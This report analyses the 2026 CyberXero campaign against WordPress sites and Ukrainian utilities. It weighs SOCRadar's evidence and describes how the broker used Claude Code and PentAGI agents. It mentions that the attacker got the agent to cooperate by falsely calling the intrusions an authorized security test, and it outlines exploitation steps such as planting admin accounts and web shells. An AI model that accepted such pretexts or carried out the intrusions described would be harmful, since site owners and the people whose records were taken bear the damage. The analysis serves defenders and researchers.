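# The CyberXero intrusions of 2026: Claude Code, WordPress sites and stolen Ukrainian records

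## What SOCRadar reported in October 2026

CyberXero is the codename of a Russian-speaking initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into computer systems and sells access to them. In early October 2026, SOCRadar, a company that sells information about cyberattacks, reported that CyberXero had broken into websites in several countries and copied personal records from four Ukrainian organizations. According to the report, the broker did part of this with Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer.

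CyberXero ran two campaigns at the same time, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026), which quotes SOCRadar's report. The automated campaign targeted WordPress sites and online shops worldwide, using publicly known security flaws to seek access and payment data. The Ukrainian campaign was slower and more selective. SOCRadar called it "curated, manual", with long reconnaissance of energy companies and utilities, including a heating provider in Kharkiv. SOCRadar also confirmed break-ins in Poland, China and the Netherlands.

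The Ukrainian utilities were chosen deliberately, but the automated campaign could target any shop owner running vulnerable software that a scanner could find.

SOCRadar reported that CyberXero reached the controls of 429 WordPress sites in a single automated run. Its other headline figures were 51 specialized AI agents and more than 628,000 records about Ukrainian individuals.

### How the news came out

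SOCRadar dates the activity to at least July 2026. It found the operation because CyberXero had left a working folder open to anyone on the internet. The Hacker News covered the report on Monday 12 October and said SOCRadar had published it "last week", so it came out between 5 and 11 October. Two more articles appeared in the security press that Monday, *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (Paganini, 2026) and *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft* (Jungco, 2026). A Ukrainian account, *Витік даних 628 тис. українців* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians") (Пушкар, 2026), followed on 13 October.

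These articles all take their figures from SOCRadar, including the number 628,000. Their agreement shows that the journalists copied the figures correctly, but it isn't further evidence that the figures are accurate.

In the headline, Paganini credits the 51 agents with stealing the records, although SOCRadar had described the work against Ukrainian energy and infrastructure as manual. In the summary, Paganini says more carefully that agents supported the attacks.

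On 12 October The Hacker News described the campaign as ongoing. It is unknown whether it has stopped since. No public news of CyberXero seems to have appeared between 13 October and early December 2026. The lack of news is weak evidence either way, because a broker whose folder has become public has good reason to move to new servers and continue under another name.

This case is easy to confuse with a separate one reported the month before, which also involved Claude, Ukraine and Russian speakers or Russian links. On 11 September, The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) summarized an Anthropic report on an espionage campaign against Ukrainian government agencies and makers of military drones. Anthropic said its identification of the group was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation that the United States and Britain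 link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. That group sought state and military secrets, while SOCRadar judges that CyberXero works for money.

### The company behind the report

SOCRadar is a threat intelligence company. It tells organizations who might attack them, how, and what attackers already have. According to its home page, *Extended Threat Intelligence Platform*, the company offers to search criminal markets, forums and Telegram channels for customers' stolen passwords, map every machine they expose to the internet, alert them when someone imitates their brand, and monitor their suppliers for breaches. It markets to energy companies and utilities, among other industries.

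Huzeyfe Onal, the chief executive, and Ahmet Kurukose, the chief technology officer, founded SOCRadar, according to the company's *About Us*, which lists more than 250 staff. *SOCRadar (US)*, an entry in TF-CSIRT's directory of security teams, lists over 180, probably from an earlier year. According to the entry, SOCRadar works with more than 500 organizations and has offices in Istanbul, Delaware, Dubai, São Paulo, Bangalore and London.

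SOCRadar gains from alarming reports because they advertise what it sells. This is common among security vendors, which produce much of what the public knows about criminal hackers and fund that research from sales. SOCRadar's record with similar finds, including several from 2026, is therefore worth examining.

In July SOCRadar published *How WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed 1.4M WordPress Sites* (2026), about a Chinese-linked group that had left its tools, logs and target lists on an open web server for 22 days. According to eSecurity Planet's *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed*, researchers cautioned that the 1.4 million figure counted sites the group meant to scan. One file alone held the addresses of more than 587,000 sites running Joomla, a competitor of WordPress. A second research team, Ctrl-Alt-Intel, removed duplicates, checked which attacks had worked and counted about 25,195 compromised sites, under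 2% of the number in the title. SOCRadar saw more than 5,700 active backdoors during its analysis.

Another SOCRadar report from 2026 covered a paid course in attacking websites with AI tools, including Claude and Google's Gemini. SOCRadar reported 272 million sites scanned and more than 2.1 million administrator logins harvested, but only 137 active backdoors.

In the latest find, from December, SOCRadar discovered a criminal's open server with the numbers of 737,793 bank cards, taken from three payment processors, according to InternetUA's *Хакер доручив ШІ-агенту шукати вразливості* (2026). The criminal had set an AI agent called Strix to look for weaknesses in 26 payment and partner services. SOCRadar noted that none of the three processors appeared in the Strix logs, and judged with medium confidence that the criminal had used a different tool, Cairn, to steal the card numbers.

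SOCRadar has experience reading folders that attackers leave open, and its analysts can be careful about what a log proves. Its titles are less reliable. For each CyberXero figure, it makes sense to check whether SOCRadar counted sites scanned, sites entered, or data actually taken.

### WordPress sites and how intruders hold them

WordPress is software for building and running a website without programming. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks internet threats, cites WordPress.org's figure that more than 43% of all websites ran on it in June 2026. Shadowserver also says it is popular with individuals, community groups and smaller businesses. Few of these owners employ anyone to handle security.

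Plugins are add-ons that give a WordPress site new functions. Each one adds code that strangers on the internet can reach and that the site's owner has to keep up to date, along with WordPress itself. The Hacker News lists a flaw in Support Board, a plugin for chat and customer support, among those CyberXero used. The flaw allows SQL injection, in which a visitor can slip commands into the site's database because the software passes along their input without proper checks. CyberXero also used a pair of WordPress flaws from 2026 known as wp2shell.

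The owner of a WordPress site controls it from the admin panel. The baker logs in there to change the opening hours, give an employee an account or install the chat plugin. An intruder who gets in can do the same things, and since plugins are programs, anyone who can install one can usually also run their own code on the server. Access to an admin panel is therefore serious even when the intruder has not yet taken or changed anything.

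Intruders who want to come back often leave a web shell, a file on the web server that lets them run commands there remotely. After exploiting a vulnerable site, the WP-SHELLSTORM group installed a disguised web shell, which eSecurity Planet describes as the group's means of persistent access. If the baker reads about the flaw a week later and updates the plugin, the update closes the original hole but doesn't remove the web shell, so the intruder still has access.

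Exfiltration is copying data out of a victim's system. If an intruder copies a heating company's subscriber list, the original stays in place, and heating and billing continue as normal. The company may not learn of the theft until somebody finds the copy. In the CyberXero case, SOCRadar found copies of victims' data in the broker's own folder.

### The coding agent and the attack software

Claude Code is an agent for programming. Unlike a chatbot, which answers in text, an agent is a language model that can use tools, see the results and choose its next step based on them. If a programmer asks why a program fails its tests, Claude Code can run the tests, read the error message, edit the faulty file and run the tests again, whether or not the programmer is watching.

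An intruder can use the same loop, because breaking into systems also consists largely of running a command, reading the result and deciding what to try next. In an earlier report on misuse of its models, Anthropic described an extortionist who had Claude Code scan thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to reach a company's network from outside, and identify the vulnerable ones. SOCRadar found Claude Code on CyberXero's main workstation, in a set-up that divided scanning, reconnaissance and exploiting flaws among the 51 agents.

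Cobalt Strike is a much older kind of tool and works without AI. It is commercial software for simulating attacks. A bank, for example, might hire testers to find out how far an intruder could get in its network. The testers place a small program on one of the bank's computers and send it commands from a server they control, which Cobalt Strike's makers call a Team Server. Criminals can use it to do the same things, and they have widely misused it to control hacked machines.

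According to The Hacker News, the broker connected its Cobalt Strike server to PentAGI, an open-source system of AI agents for testing computer security, and used the two together to prepare malware and carry out attacks. The broker thus used AI in two places, with Anthropic's Claude Code on the workstation and PentAGI, which is not an Anthropic product, on the control server.

### What a broker sells

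Criminals have separated the work of getting into a network from the work of making money from it. The security vendor Darktrace describes this arrangement in *socgholish from loader and c2 activity to ransomhub deployment*. Initial access brokers work alongside the operators of loaders, small programs that bring in other malicious software. The loader operators gain covert access to a network and hand it to ransomware affiliates, who encrypt the victim's files and demand payment to restore them. The affiliates usually get their ransomware from somebody else in return for a share of the payment.

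SocGholish, the loader in Darktrace's account, shows how an ordinary WordPress site fits into this chain. Its operators look for sites with outdated software and add a malicious script through an unpatched plugin or some other flaw. The site keeps working, but some visitors see a message telling them to update their browser, and the update is the loader. If a visitor installs it at work, the operators gain a foothold in the employer's network, which they can pass on to other criminals. Shadowserver writes that the group has allegedly supplied access this way since at least 2018 to criminals such as the Russian group Evil Corp.

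Police forces from several countries acted against SocGholish in June 2026. Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame* reports that they recovered stolen administrator logins for WordPress sites and passed them to Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious software and is helping with the clean-up.

CyberXero did not necessarily use its WordPress sites as SocGholish did. Web shells can also be sold, and SOCRadar described WP-SHELLSTORM as a business that sold them. This division of labor makes the harm from any broker hard to count. The owner of a hacked site may not notice any loss, and the buyer may wait months before using the access. The person eventually harmed may be a visitor to the site, or the visitor's employer, who has never heard of the broker.

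## Checking the evidence from the attacker's exposed folder

Nearly everything known about CyberXero comes from the broker's own files. When a visitor requests a folder that has no page in it, some web servers list the folder's contents, and anyone who finds the address can download everything. Security researchers call this an open directory. Дунаев (2026) writes in *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians") that SOCRadar found CyberXero's open directory almost by chance, and dates SOCRadar's report to 6 October.

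The Hacker News reports that the folder held logs of AI sessions, scripts containing access tokens, attack tools, reconnaissance results, configuration files for the AI agents, and data copied from victims. It was the live working folder of a Linux workstation, so SOCRadar was looking at an operation in progress.

A similar find from the same summer helps in judging these files. CloudSEK, another threat intelligence company, found the home folder of a Chinese-speaking criminal who was also using AI agents to attack WordPress sites. Panwar, who wrote up the case for CloudSEK, reports that the operator was running the simple file server included with the Python programming language and had set no password. People often run this server for a few minutes to move files between machines, but here it exposed 142,262 files to the whole internet. Panwar explains in detail how CloudSEK decided which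 files to believe.

### What each kind of file can prove

Most of an attacker's working files were never meant for an audience, so the attacker has less reason to exaggerate in them than a seller does in an advertisement on a criminal forum. The files can still be misleading, and some kinds are much better evidence than others.

The log of an AI session contains what the person typed, what the model replied, the commands the agent ran and their output. It is good evidence of what the attacker attempted and in what order. With enough logs, investigators can also learn a great deal about the person. ZN.ua's *Хакер-новачок зламав 14 компаній за допомогою Claude і Codex* ("Novice hacker broke into 14 companies using Claude and Codex") reports that researchers at OALABS went through more than a thousand sessions and identified the attacker.

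A session log is weaker evidence of success. An agent may report that it has broken into a site when it has only reached the login page, and the attacker may believe it. Scanning tools make the same kind of error. In the CloudSEK case, the operator scanned 6,326 targets for one flaw, and the results marked three as confirmed high risk. The operator's follow-up tests got no response showing that the attack had worked on any of the three, so CloudSEK counted no break-ins from that scan. For the operator's chosen cryptocurrency targets, CloudSEK disregarded the operator's claims of success and counted only entries with evidence of retrieved data or passwords, of which there were about 34.

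These logs also contain lies that the attacker told the model. SOCRadar found that CyberXero had described the work to the agent as an authorized security test of the broker's own systems. The operator CloudSEK described gave the same pretext for one unrelated target after another. Someone who saw a single session might take it for legitimate testing, so it matters that both folders also held stolen data.

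The stolen data is the strongest evidence in the folder, because finding a heating company's subscriber list on a criminal's computer shows that the list leaked. Дунаев reports that SOCRadar found 564,073 subscriber entries from the Kharkiv heating provider and 213,340 entries from its login logs, with dates and IP addresses. The logs could help date the theft, since nobody could have copied them before their latest entry.

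Finding a stolen file in a criminal's folder doesn't establish how the criminal got it. The operator CloudSEK described had private keys or recovery phrases for hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets. Panwar traced them to four fake sites run by a different criminal, who had tricked people into typing in their recovery phrases and then left the database open. The operator had read that database, not broken into a trading service as the keys might at first suggest. Some of CyberXero's Ukrainian data could likewise have come from an older leak or another thief. SOCRadar calls the exfiltration from all four organizations confirmed. The best support for that would be session logs or scripts that show the copying itself.

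Reconnaissance results are much weaker evidence, showing only whom the attacker was interested in. According to Дунаев, CyberXero scouted seven Ukrainian energy and utility companies where SOCRadar confirmed no break-in. SOCRadar did not name them, but its descriptions included the national grid operator and the country's largest private energy group, which some Ukrainian outlets took to be Ukrenergo and DTEK. SOCRadar reported only scouting of these two companies, so its findings don't support claims that data was stolen from them. Attackers can also scout far more targets than they break into. The operator CloudSEK described had collected details of 3.4 million hosts and planted administrator accounts on 8,996 sites, less than 0.3% of that number.

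Attack tools show what an intruder could have done. CloudSEK found a nearly complete system for sending hidden commands to hacked machines through a public blockchain, and an accompanying research paper. But the operator's command history showed no sign that the system had been used, the associated wallets had never made a transaction on the live blockchain, and most of the system's commands only wrote a line to a log. Panwar concluded that the operator had never deployed it. A tool is more informative when the folder also contains a record of its use, as it did for the automated run in which CyberXero reached 429 WordPress admin panels.

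The agent configurations are the likely source of the number 51. They show how the broker divided up the work, but not how much each agent did, if any. Claude Code sends its requests to a language model over the internet, and a user can redirect them to another company's model, so finding Claude Code on an attacker's machine doesn't establish that Anthropic's model was used. The operator CloudSEK described ran Claude Code alongside several other agents but sent all their traffic through a private server to a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In CyberXero's case, the configuration files should show where the requests went.

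Access tokens work like passwords for online services. An attacker whose script contains a token could probably get into an account, which might be a victim's or the attacker's own. Researchers could test directly whether a token still works by using it, but they have no right to log in to a stranger's account. CloudSEK's analysts used none of the credentials they found.

Tokens and keys can also help link servers. Дунаев writes that SOCRadar used the folder to reconstruct eight linked machines. Such links need careful checking, because an attacker's files contain many addresses that belong to other people. CloudSEK attributed a second server to the operator it was investigating based on three separate traces, including about 800 log lines from AI requests that had passed through the server. Four other servers, which the operator could open with a key found in the folder, belonged to victims.

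### Did Claude Code steal the records?

The usual short version of the story is that CyberXero used Claude Code to steal 628,000 Ukrainian records. The published evidence supports something weaker.

The 429 admin panels came from the automated worldwide campaign, but The Hacker News lists the Kharkiv heating provider as a target of the manual Ukrainian campaign. If the 628,000 total includes all of that company's subscriber entries, they make up about 90% of it. (The total can't also include all the login entries, because the two Kharkiv figures add up to more than 777,000.) So most of the records seem to have come from the manual campaign, where SOCRadar saw a person doing much of the work. The other three organizations account for roughly 64,000 records, and it is unclear which campaign reached them.

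"Manual" work can still involve AI. The word could fairly describe someone who gives Claude Code one task at a time and reads every answer before going on. CyberXero's 51 agents also covered post-exploitation, the work an intruder does once inside a system, which can include finding and copying data. Claude Code may well have helped with the theft. But The Hacker News and Дунаев both describe the theft without naming the tool that copied the records, and Дунаев mentions Claude Code only for finding targets and for reconnaissance.

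SOCRadar may be able to settle this, since it found both the session logs and the stolen files. If a log shows the agent copying the subscriber list at a time that matches the file's date, that would be close to proof. SOCRadar compared an agent's logs with the list of victims in this way when it examined the December bank-card thefts.

The headlines differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. The Hacker News wrote, defensibly, that CyberXero used Claude Code "in" a campaign that stole the records. Jungco ties the tool to the "data theft" itself. Nothing published so far supports Paganini's headline about the 51 agents.

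### Confirmation from outside SOCRadar

Nobody outside SOCRadar appears to have publicly confirmed any part of the case. Дунаев wrote on 13 October that neither the affected companies nor Ukraine's cybersecurity agencies had commented. SOCRadar withheld the victims' names, which makes it harder for journalists to check with them. The researchers had found no sign that anyone had sold or published the data, so other researchers apparently have no sample to test.

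Anthropic could check part of the story against its own records if CyberXero's requests really went to its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes CyberXero's first known weeks. It came out in September, before SOCRadar's report, and Anthropic seems to have made no public statement about CyberXero since.

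Other researchers could check the rest if SOCRadar shared its copy of the folder or if they had made their own in time. In the WP-SHELLSTORM case, an outside count was much lower, which shows why a second analysis is useful. No second team appears to have published one of CyberXero's files.

SOCRadar's commercial interest is a reason to be wary of its largest numbers and its choice of emphasis, but a much weaker reason to suspect that it made the case up. A Kharkiv heating company with more than half a million subscriber entries is easy to identify, and it could have denied the theft. Its silence doesn't confirm the theft, though, because a utility in a country at war has other reasons to say nothing. CyberXero probably existed and held the Kharkiv data. The accuracy of the exact counts and of the account of AI's role depends on how carefully SOCRadar read the files.

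### Why the known cases may be unusual

CyberXero, CloudSEK's operator, the WP-SHELLSTORM group and the bank-card thief of December all made the same mistake of leaving a server open. A new extortion group called Aur0ra did too, according to *Російськомовні хакери використали Cursor для кібератак* ("Russian-speaking hackers used Cursor for cyberattacks") (Алексєєв, 2026), which relays a Reuters story. The security company Gambit Security found the group's server and learned from it that the attackers had used Cursor, an AI programming assistant, against at least seven companies.

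This creates a selection effect. Researchers learn most about intruders who accidentally leave a folder exposed, so the known cases probably include too many careless operators and too few careful ones. If criminals with AI agents look sloppy in these cases, that is partly because of how researchers found them.

Careless operators can still do serious damage. SOCRadar's *Operation Talked* describes a 14-month Russia-linked espionage campaign whose operators also left 8,436 files in an open directory, yet broke into nine Ukrainian defense and aerospace contractors.

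The effect also distorts estimates of how common AI-assisted intrusion is. Victims often can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent the requests their server received, but the attacker's session logs show which it was. An intrusion is therefore much more likely to be recorded as AI-assisted if somebody finds the attacker's folder, and may otherwise be recorded as an ordinary break-in.

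Model providers can find some of the others because they can watch for abuse without waiting for a criminal to make a mistake. But a provider sees only the requests sent to its own models. Panwar believes that the operator CloudSEK investigated used the Zhipu model partly to save money and partly to avoid the attention of the large AI companies. Without the open folder, neither those companies nor CloudSEK would likely have noticed that operator's use of AI.

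## Judging who CyberXero is and what it wants

SOCRadar describes CyberXero as a Russian-speaking, financially motivated initial access broker active since at least July 2026. Some parts of that profile are better supported by evidence than others.

The broker was active by July 2026, which is presumably the earliest activity SOCRadar could date from the exposed folder, but may have worked from other machines before then. The date is consistent with the tools, since attacks through the wp2shell flaws were already growing in July.

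SOCRadar probably identified the language from the AI session logs, where the broker typed instructions. People have little reason to fake a language when talking to their own software, so "Russian-speaking" is likely correct. But speaking Russian doesn't establish nationality. Millions of people in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Latvia speak it, and much of organized cybercrime does business in it. In July 2025, police in Kyiv arrested the suspected administrator of XSS, one of the best-known Russian-language crime forums. The broker's working hours wouldn't establish nationality either, because Minsk keeps Moscow time all year and Riga does in summer, when all of CyberXero's known activity took place.

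There is good evidence that the automated campaign had a financial motive. The Hacker News reported that the campaign sought payment data as well as access, and card numbers from online shops are of little use to a spy. SOCRadar also found that part of the broker's infrastructure existed to make money. This evidence does not explain why the same person spent time on Ukrainian utilities.

The claim that CyberXero is a broker is the weakest part of the profile. A broker sells access, but the public accounts describe no advertisement, price or buyer. SOCRadar seems to have inferred the sales because CyberXero collected access to many unrelated systems and nobody has reported an extortion demand. A thief who used the stolen card data personally could leave much the same traces. Searching crime forums for the name may not help, because The Hacker News calls CyberXero a codename, which suggests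 that researchers chose it.

### One person or a group?

SOCRadar uses "threat actor", the industry's neutral term for one person or a group. The broker had one main workstation, and with 51 agents dividing up the work, one person could plausibly have run both campaigns.

SOCRadar's profile is compatible with one person, but no published evidence rules out several. A small group could share a workstation, or a partner could handle the sales from elsewhere. The session logs might help settle this, since instructions given at the same moment or in clearly different styles would point to more than one person.

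CyberXero's tools also hint at its standing among criminals. In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, BushidoToken (2026) observes that newer and smaller extortion crews are trying out AI attack systems such as PentAGI, while affiliates of leading ransomware operations such as Akira and Qilin are "conspicuously absent" from the trend. One of the newer crews, WhiteArmor, ran its AI system on the same rented server infrastructure as its original public website. With its PentAGI installation and open folder, CyberXero looks more like these experimenters than like an established professional. The comparison is loose because BushidoToken was writing about ransomware crews, and a broker does different work.

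### How access brokers make money

An access broker might sell an employee's company VPN login, control of an administrator account, or a web shell. Brokers advertise on crime forums and in Telegram channels, or sell privately to customers they already know. An advertisement typically gives the victim's country, industry and revenue but leaves out its name, because a rival who knew it could break in first and a victim who saw it could cut off the access.

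Rapid7, a security company, studied offers from the second half of 2024 on the forums XSS, Exploit and BreachForums. It reported in 2025 that the average asking price was just over $2,700, and that nearly 40% of offers were priced between $500 and $1,000. Ransomware affiliates can easily afford this, because a single ransom may bring in hundreds of times as much.

These are prices for access to organizations' networks. The admin panel of a bakery's website is worth far less, so multiplying CyberXero's 429 panels by $2,700 would give a meaningless figure. A broker with many small sites has to sell them cheaply in bulk, use them to attack visitors, or search them for the few that give access to something valuable.

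The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another intruder who used Claude Code and did the last of these. The intruder scanned millions of targets for one flaw and broke into more than 900. Software automatically scored the hits and collected passwords and keys. The intruder then sorted the victims, checked whether the stolen data was valid, and concentrated on some of the victims.

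CloudSEK's *Access for Sale* offers the best comparison with a broker whose customers are easier to see. It describes a Russia-linked operator who also left a server exposed and who broke in through internet-facing equipment in more than a dozen countries. At victims including schools, hospitals and government bodies, the operator gained full control of Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions across an organization's network. In several confirmed cases, ransomware groups claimed the same organizations as victims within weeks.

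Two criminals can find the same security hole independently, so one match would prove little, but several within weeks are hard to explain by chance. CloudSEK concluded that the operator supplied access to extortionists. Nobody has published a comparable match for CyberXero's victims.

Buyers can also resell stolen access, as Cyber Security News notes in its account of the CloudSEK case. The eventual attacker may therefore have bought it from someone who never dealt with the original broker.

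### The eight machines

SOCRadar mapped eight machines, which The Hacker News calls nodes, and gave them separate jobs.

| Part of the infrastructure | Its job |
|---|---|
| Linux workstation | The broker's main computer, where Claude Code ran |
| Scanner | Looks for promising targets |
| Provisioning server | Probably sets up and configures the other machines |
| Payload staging servers | Hold malicious files until a hacked machine fetches them |
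| Cobalt Strike Team Server | Sends commands to hacked machines, and also runs PentAGI |
| Monetization infrastructure | Earns money from the intrusions, by a method not yet public |

If the Team Server is one of the eight and there were two staging servers, the list accounts for seven machines. The eighth may be a third staging server or have a use that The Hacker News doesn't mention.

Intruders commonly split their work across servers like this. If a hosting company shuts down the scanner after complaints, the Team Server keeps running and the intruder keeps control of the machines already hacked. One person can rent eight servers cheaply, so the arrangement doesn't require a large organization or a state budget.

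Investigators could learn the most about the broker's business from the monetization infrastructure. It might be a storefront for stolen access, which would confirm that CyberXero is a broker. If it instead collects card details from hacked shops, "card thief" would better describe at least part of the operation. Investigators might also be able to identify customers from payment records there.

### Why Ukrainian utilities?

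Running a mass campaign alongside a selective one is not unusual, even for an attacker who wants money. The Chinese-speaking operator who attacked WordPress sites and cryptocurrency companies did both, and CloudSEK judged that operator to be financially motivated. It is harder to explain why someone attacking online shops for profit would also study Ukrainian energy companies by hand, since a heating provider in Kharkiv does not hold money that a thief can take at once, as a cryptocurrency company does.

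Resale is the simplest explanation. Automation finds many targets where access sells cheaply, which gives the broker time to work on a few where it sells for more. A utility can't easily tolerate an interruption, especially with winter coming, and extortionists look for victims under that kind of pressure. It also holds customer data that fraudsters can use. A Russian-speaking broker would find Ukrainian companies easier to study than, say, Dutch ones, because many of their documents and staff use a language the broker can read.

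But a Ukrainian utility in the fifth year of a full-scale war is an unpromising target for ransom, and a broker looking only for rich victims could find better ones in western Europe. CyberXero also scouted seven other Ukrainian energy and utility companies, which suggests an interest in the sector. The resale explanation would be much stronger if the folder held sales messages about the Ukrainian networks, or similar hand-made studies of utilities in other countries.

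The broker may also have chosen Ukraine out of patriotism, which is compatible with working for money. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland*, reports that the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) launched "Patriotic Online Games", which offer patriotic Russians cryptocurrency for attacking European targets. Someone who earns a living from hacked shops could attack Ukrainian companies on the side, and if that person lives in Russia, the police there are unlikely to object.

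What CyberXero did with the data fits a patriotic motive less well. Patriotic hackers usually want an audience, but as far as SOCRadar could tell, the broker published none of the hundreds of thousands of records it copied. The automated campaign shows no political pattern either, since it hit whoever ran the vulnerable software. Remarks about the war in the broker's notes or a plan to leak the records would support a patriotic motive. So would a target list that deliberately left out Russian companies, though the broker might also omit them for fear of the Russian police.

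### The case for a state customer

Russian state hackers have long been interested in this kind of company. LevelBlue's *The Russia-Ukraine Cyber War Part 3* describes a January 2024 attack on Lvivteploenergo, which supplies heat in Lviv, and a disrupted plan by APT44 to attack twenty Ukrainian energy enterprises. APT44, also called Sandworm, is a unit of Russian military intelligence. Access to a heating company is valuable to such a unit whether or not the company can pay a ransom.

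Access to a hacked system can be useful to a state long before any sabotage. SSSCIP, the Ukrainian government's cybersecurity service, found that attackers increasingly treat a break-in as a foothold for later operations. In some incidents they returned to systems they had hacked before, possibly to check whether the old passwords still worked and whether anyone had fixed the flaw. A state customer might buy access in October and not use it until January.

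The group that breaks into a system may not be the one that damages it. The Hacker News' *Russia-Linked Hackers Used New Mesh Network Backdoor in Destructive Ukraine Attack* (2026) describes how Sandworm wiped the systems of a Ukrainian logistics company in September 2025, after a different group, UAC-0099, had gained access and installed a backdoor. The case shows that Sandworm's victims can include companies that another group broke into, but it doesn't show Sandworm buying access, because UAC-0099 isn't known as a commercial broker.

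Nothing published connects CyberXero to Sandworm or any other state group. SOCRadar read the files and still called the broker financially motivated. The use of Claude Code does not suggest state backing either, because both spies and ordinary criminals use Anthropic's models, as the separate Midnight Blizzard-linked case shows.

The contents of the stolen files could change this assessment. Paganini mentions "sensitive data from energy infrastructure" among them but doesn't specify in that summary what it was. Subscriber names and addresses would interest a fraudster as much as an intelligence officer. Network diagrams or details of heating controls would have few uses outside sabotage or espionage.

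Working for a state would also leave different traces from selling to one. An employee or contractor gets tasks, so the broker's messages might contain a list of companies from someone else and show payment that didn't depend on a sale. A seller chooses the targets, breaks in and then looks for a buyer. That buyer could be an intelligence service using an ordinary forum account, and the broker might never know.

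### GREYVIBE and other mixed cases

GREYVIBE, a Russia-linked group, is often cited as an example of overlap between criminals and the state. The Finnish security company WithSecure made the group public on 28 May 2026. Hassan Nejad's original research report, *GREYVIBE*, traces its activity against Ukraine and Ukraine-related targets back to at least August 2025. The group used targeted phishing emails and fake captcha pages, which imitate the test that checks whether a visitor is human. Nejad found no definitive link to any group that researchers already tracked.

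WithSecure (2026) lists military personnel, government bodies and businesses in Ukraine among GREYVIBE's targets, along with some European organizations. The company calls the operations "state-aligned", which describes whose interests they serve but leaves open who ordered them. SecurityWeek's *Russia-Linked 'GreyVibe' Attackers Use AI to Supercharge Cyberattacks* reports that the researchers were confident that the operators spoke Russian and worked in the Moscow time zone, but less sure whether they were criminals, state hackers or a mixture. GREYVIBE is therefore a possible hybrid, and citing it as a proven one overstates the researchers' finding.

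GREYVIBE resembles CyberXero in some ways. Both used AI heavily against Ukrainian targets, and Malpedia, a malware catalog run by Germany's Fraunhofer institute, rates GREYVIBE's sophistication as low to moderate. But GREYVIBE concentrated on Ukraine, including its military, while CyberXero spent much of its effort on websites around the world. Researchers also found that GREYVIBE shared control servers and tools with other groups. If CyberXero's eight machines showed a similar overlap with a known state group, that would be stronger evidence of state involvement than the nationality of its victims, although criminals also rent servers and tools from one another.

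The broker in *Access for Sale* is a closer match. That operator sold access around the world for months and then, late in the period CloudSEK could see, turned to Ukrainian targets, using Sliver, a tool like Cobalt Strike for controlling hacked machines. *Российские хакеры продают доступ к сетям* ("Russian hackers sell access to networks"; Гайдамашко, 2026) goes further and says the group spied on Ukraine's defense sector in the interests of Russia's intelligence services. If that is right, an access broker was also serving a state only a few months before SOCRadar's report.

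CyberXero's Ukrainian victims were utilities, which have some value to extortionists and fraudsters as well as to spies. Most likely, the broker expected to sell the access or the data and didn't much care who bought it. A Russian agency could then have been a customer without having given any orders. Confidence in this explanation should be low until somebody publishes the broker's messages or identifies a buyer.

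## Tracing the automated campaign against WordPress sites

CyberXero's folder held the results of at least one run of the automated campaign. The Hacker News reports that in this run the broker's software scanned 4,708 targets, confirmed access to 429 WordPress admin panels and then planted 32 web shells within 61 seconds.

### From a list of sites to an admin panel

Nobody has published how the broker's scanner picked its targets. WordPress sites are easy to recognize because their public pages usually contain telltale file names and often version numbers. A scanner can visit thousands of sites, record what software each one runs and compare it with public lists of flaws.

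CyberXero then tried known ways to break in. Besides wp2shell and the Support Board flaw, these included password spraying, according to Koudal's *WordPress security warnings*. Password spraying means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Koudal writes for a security plugin maker and is summarizing SOCRadar's report, so this extra detail comes from the same source. Password spraying matters to site owners because no update protects a site whose administrator has an easily guessed password. No public figures show how many of the 429 panels CyberXero reached by each method.

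After breaking into a site, CyberXero left behind a new administrator account with a partly random name and a web shell installed as a plugin, according to Koudal. The broker probably used the account to install the shell, since administrators can normally install plugins. Both gave the broker a way back in. If the site's owner deleted the shell but overlooked the account, the broker could still log in and install another.

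### The two flaws

wp2shell is a pair of flaws in WordPress itself, so a site could be vulnerable without having a single plugin. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber discovered it with the help of an OpenAI model, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026). WordPress lets other programs send it several requests in one batch. Because of the first flaw, WordPress could confuse the requests in a batch, and some input then escaped the usual checks. The second flaw allowed SQL injection into the site's database. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), from a company that sells a firewall for WordPress, explains that a stranger could combine the two to create an administrator account and run code on the server.

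The Support Board flaw, CVE-2026-4815, also involves the database, letting an attacker read, add, change and delete entries, according to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Support Board from Schiocco* (2026), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The attacker has to be logged in, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-4815*, but INCIBE's rating indicates that an account with few privileges is enough. CyberXero might have obtained such accounts by guessing passwords or by registering on sites that allow it, but the public reports don't cover this.

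The table's wp2shell dates and versions come from Wordfence, and its Support Board data comes from INCIBE. The wp2shell severity scores come from *CSIC Cyber Advisory Chained Vulnerabilities Impacting WordPress Core*, a notice from California's emergency services office (Cal OES).

| | wp2shell | Support Board flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137 | CVE-2026-4815 |
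| Account the attacker needs | None | One with few privileges |
| Versions at risk | WordPress 6.9 before 6.9.5 and 7.0 before 7.0.2; in 6.8 before 6.8.6, only the database flaw | Support Board 3.7.7 and earlier |
| Severity, out of 10 | 9.8 for the first flaw; 5.9 for the second alone, 9.1 in combination | 8.7 |
| Date of the fix | 17 July 2026 | February 2025 |
| Public disclosure | 17 July 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
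| First known attacks | Evening of 17 July 2026 | No public date; SOCRadar reported CyberXero's use in October 2026 |

The full wp2shell attack worked only on versions of WordPress released since December 2025, so it threatened sites whose owners had kept them fairly current. Sites that had not been updated since 2024 were immune to it, though they were probably vulnerable to many older attacks.

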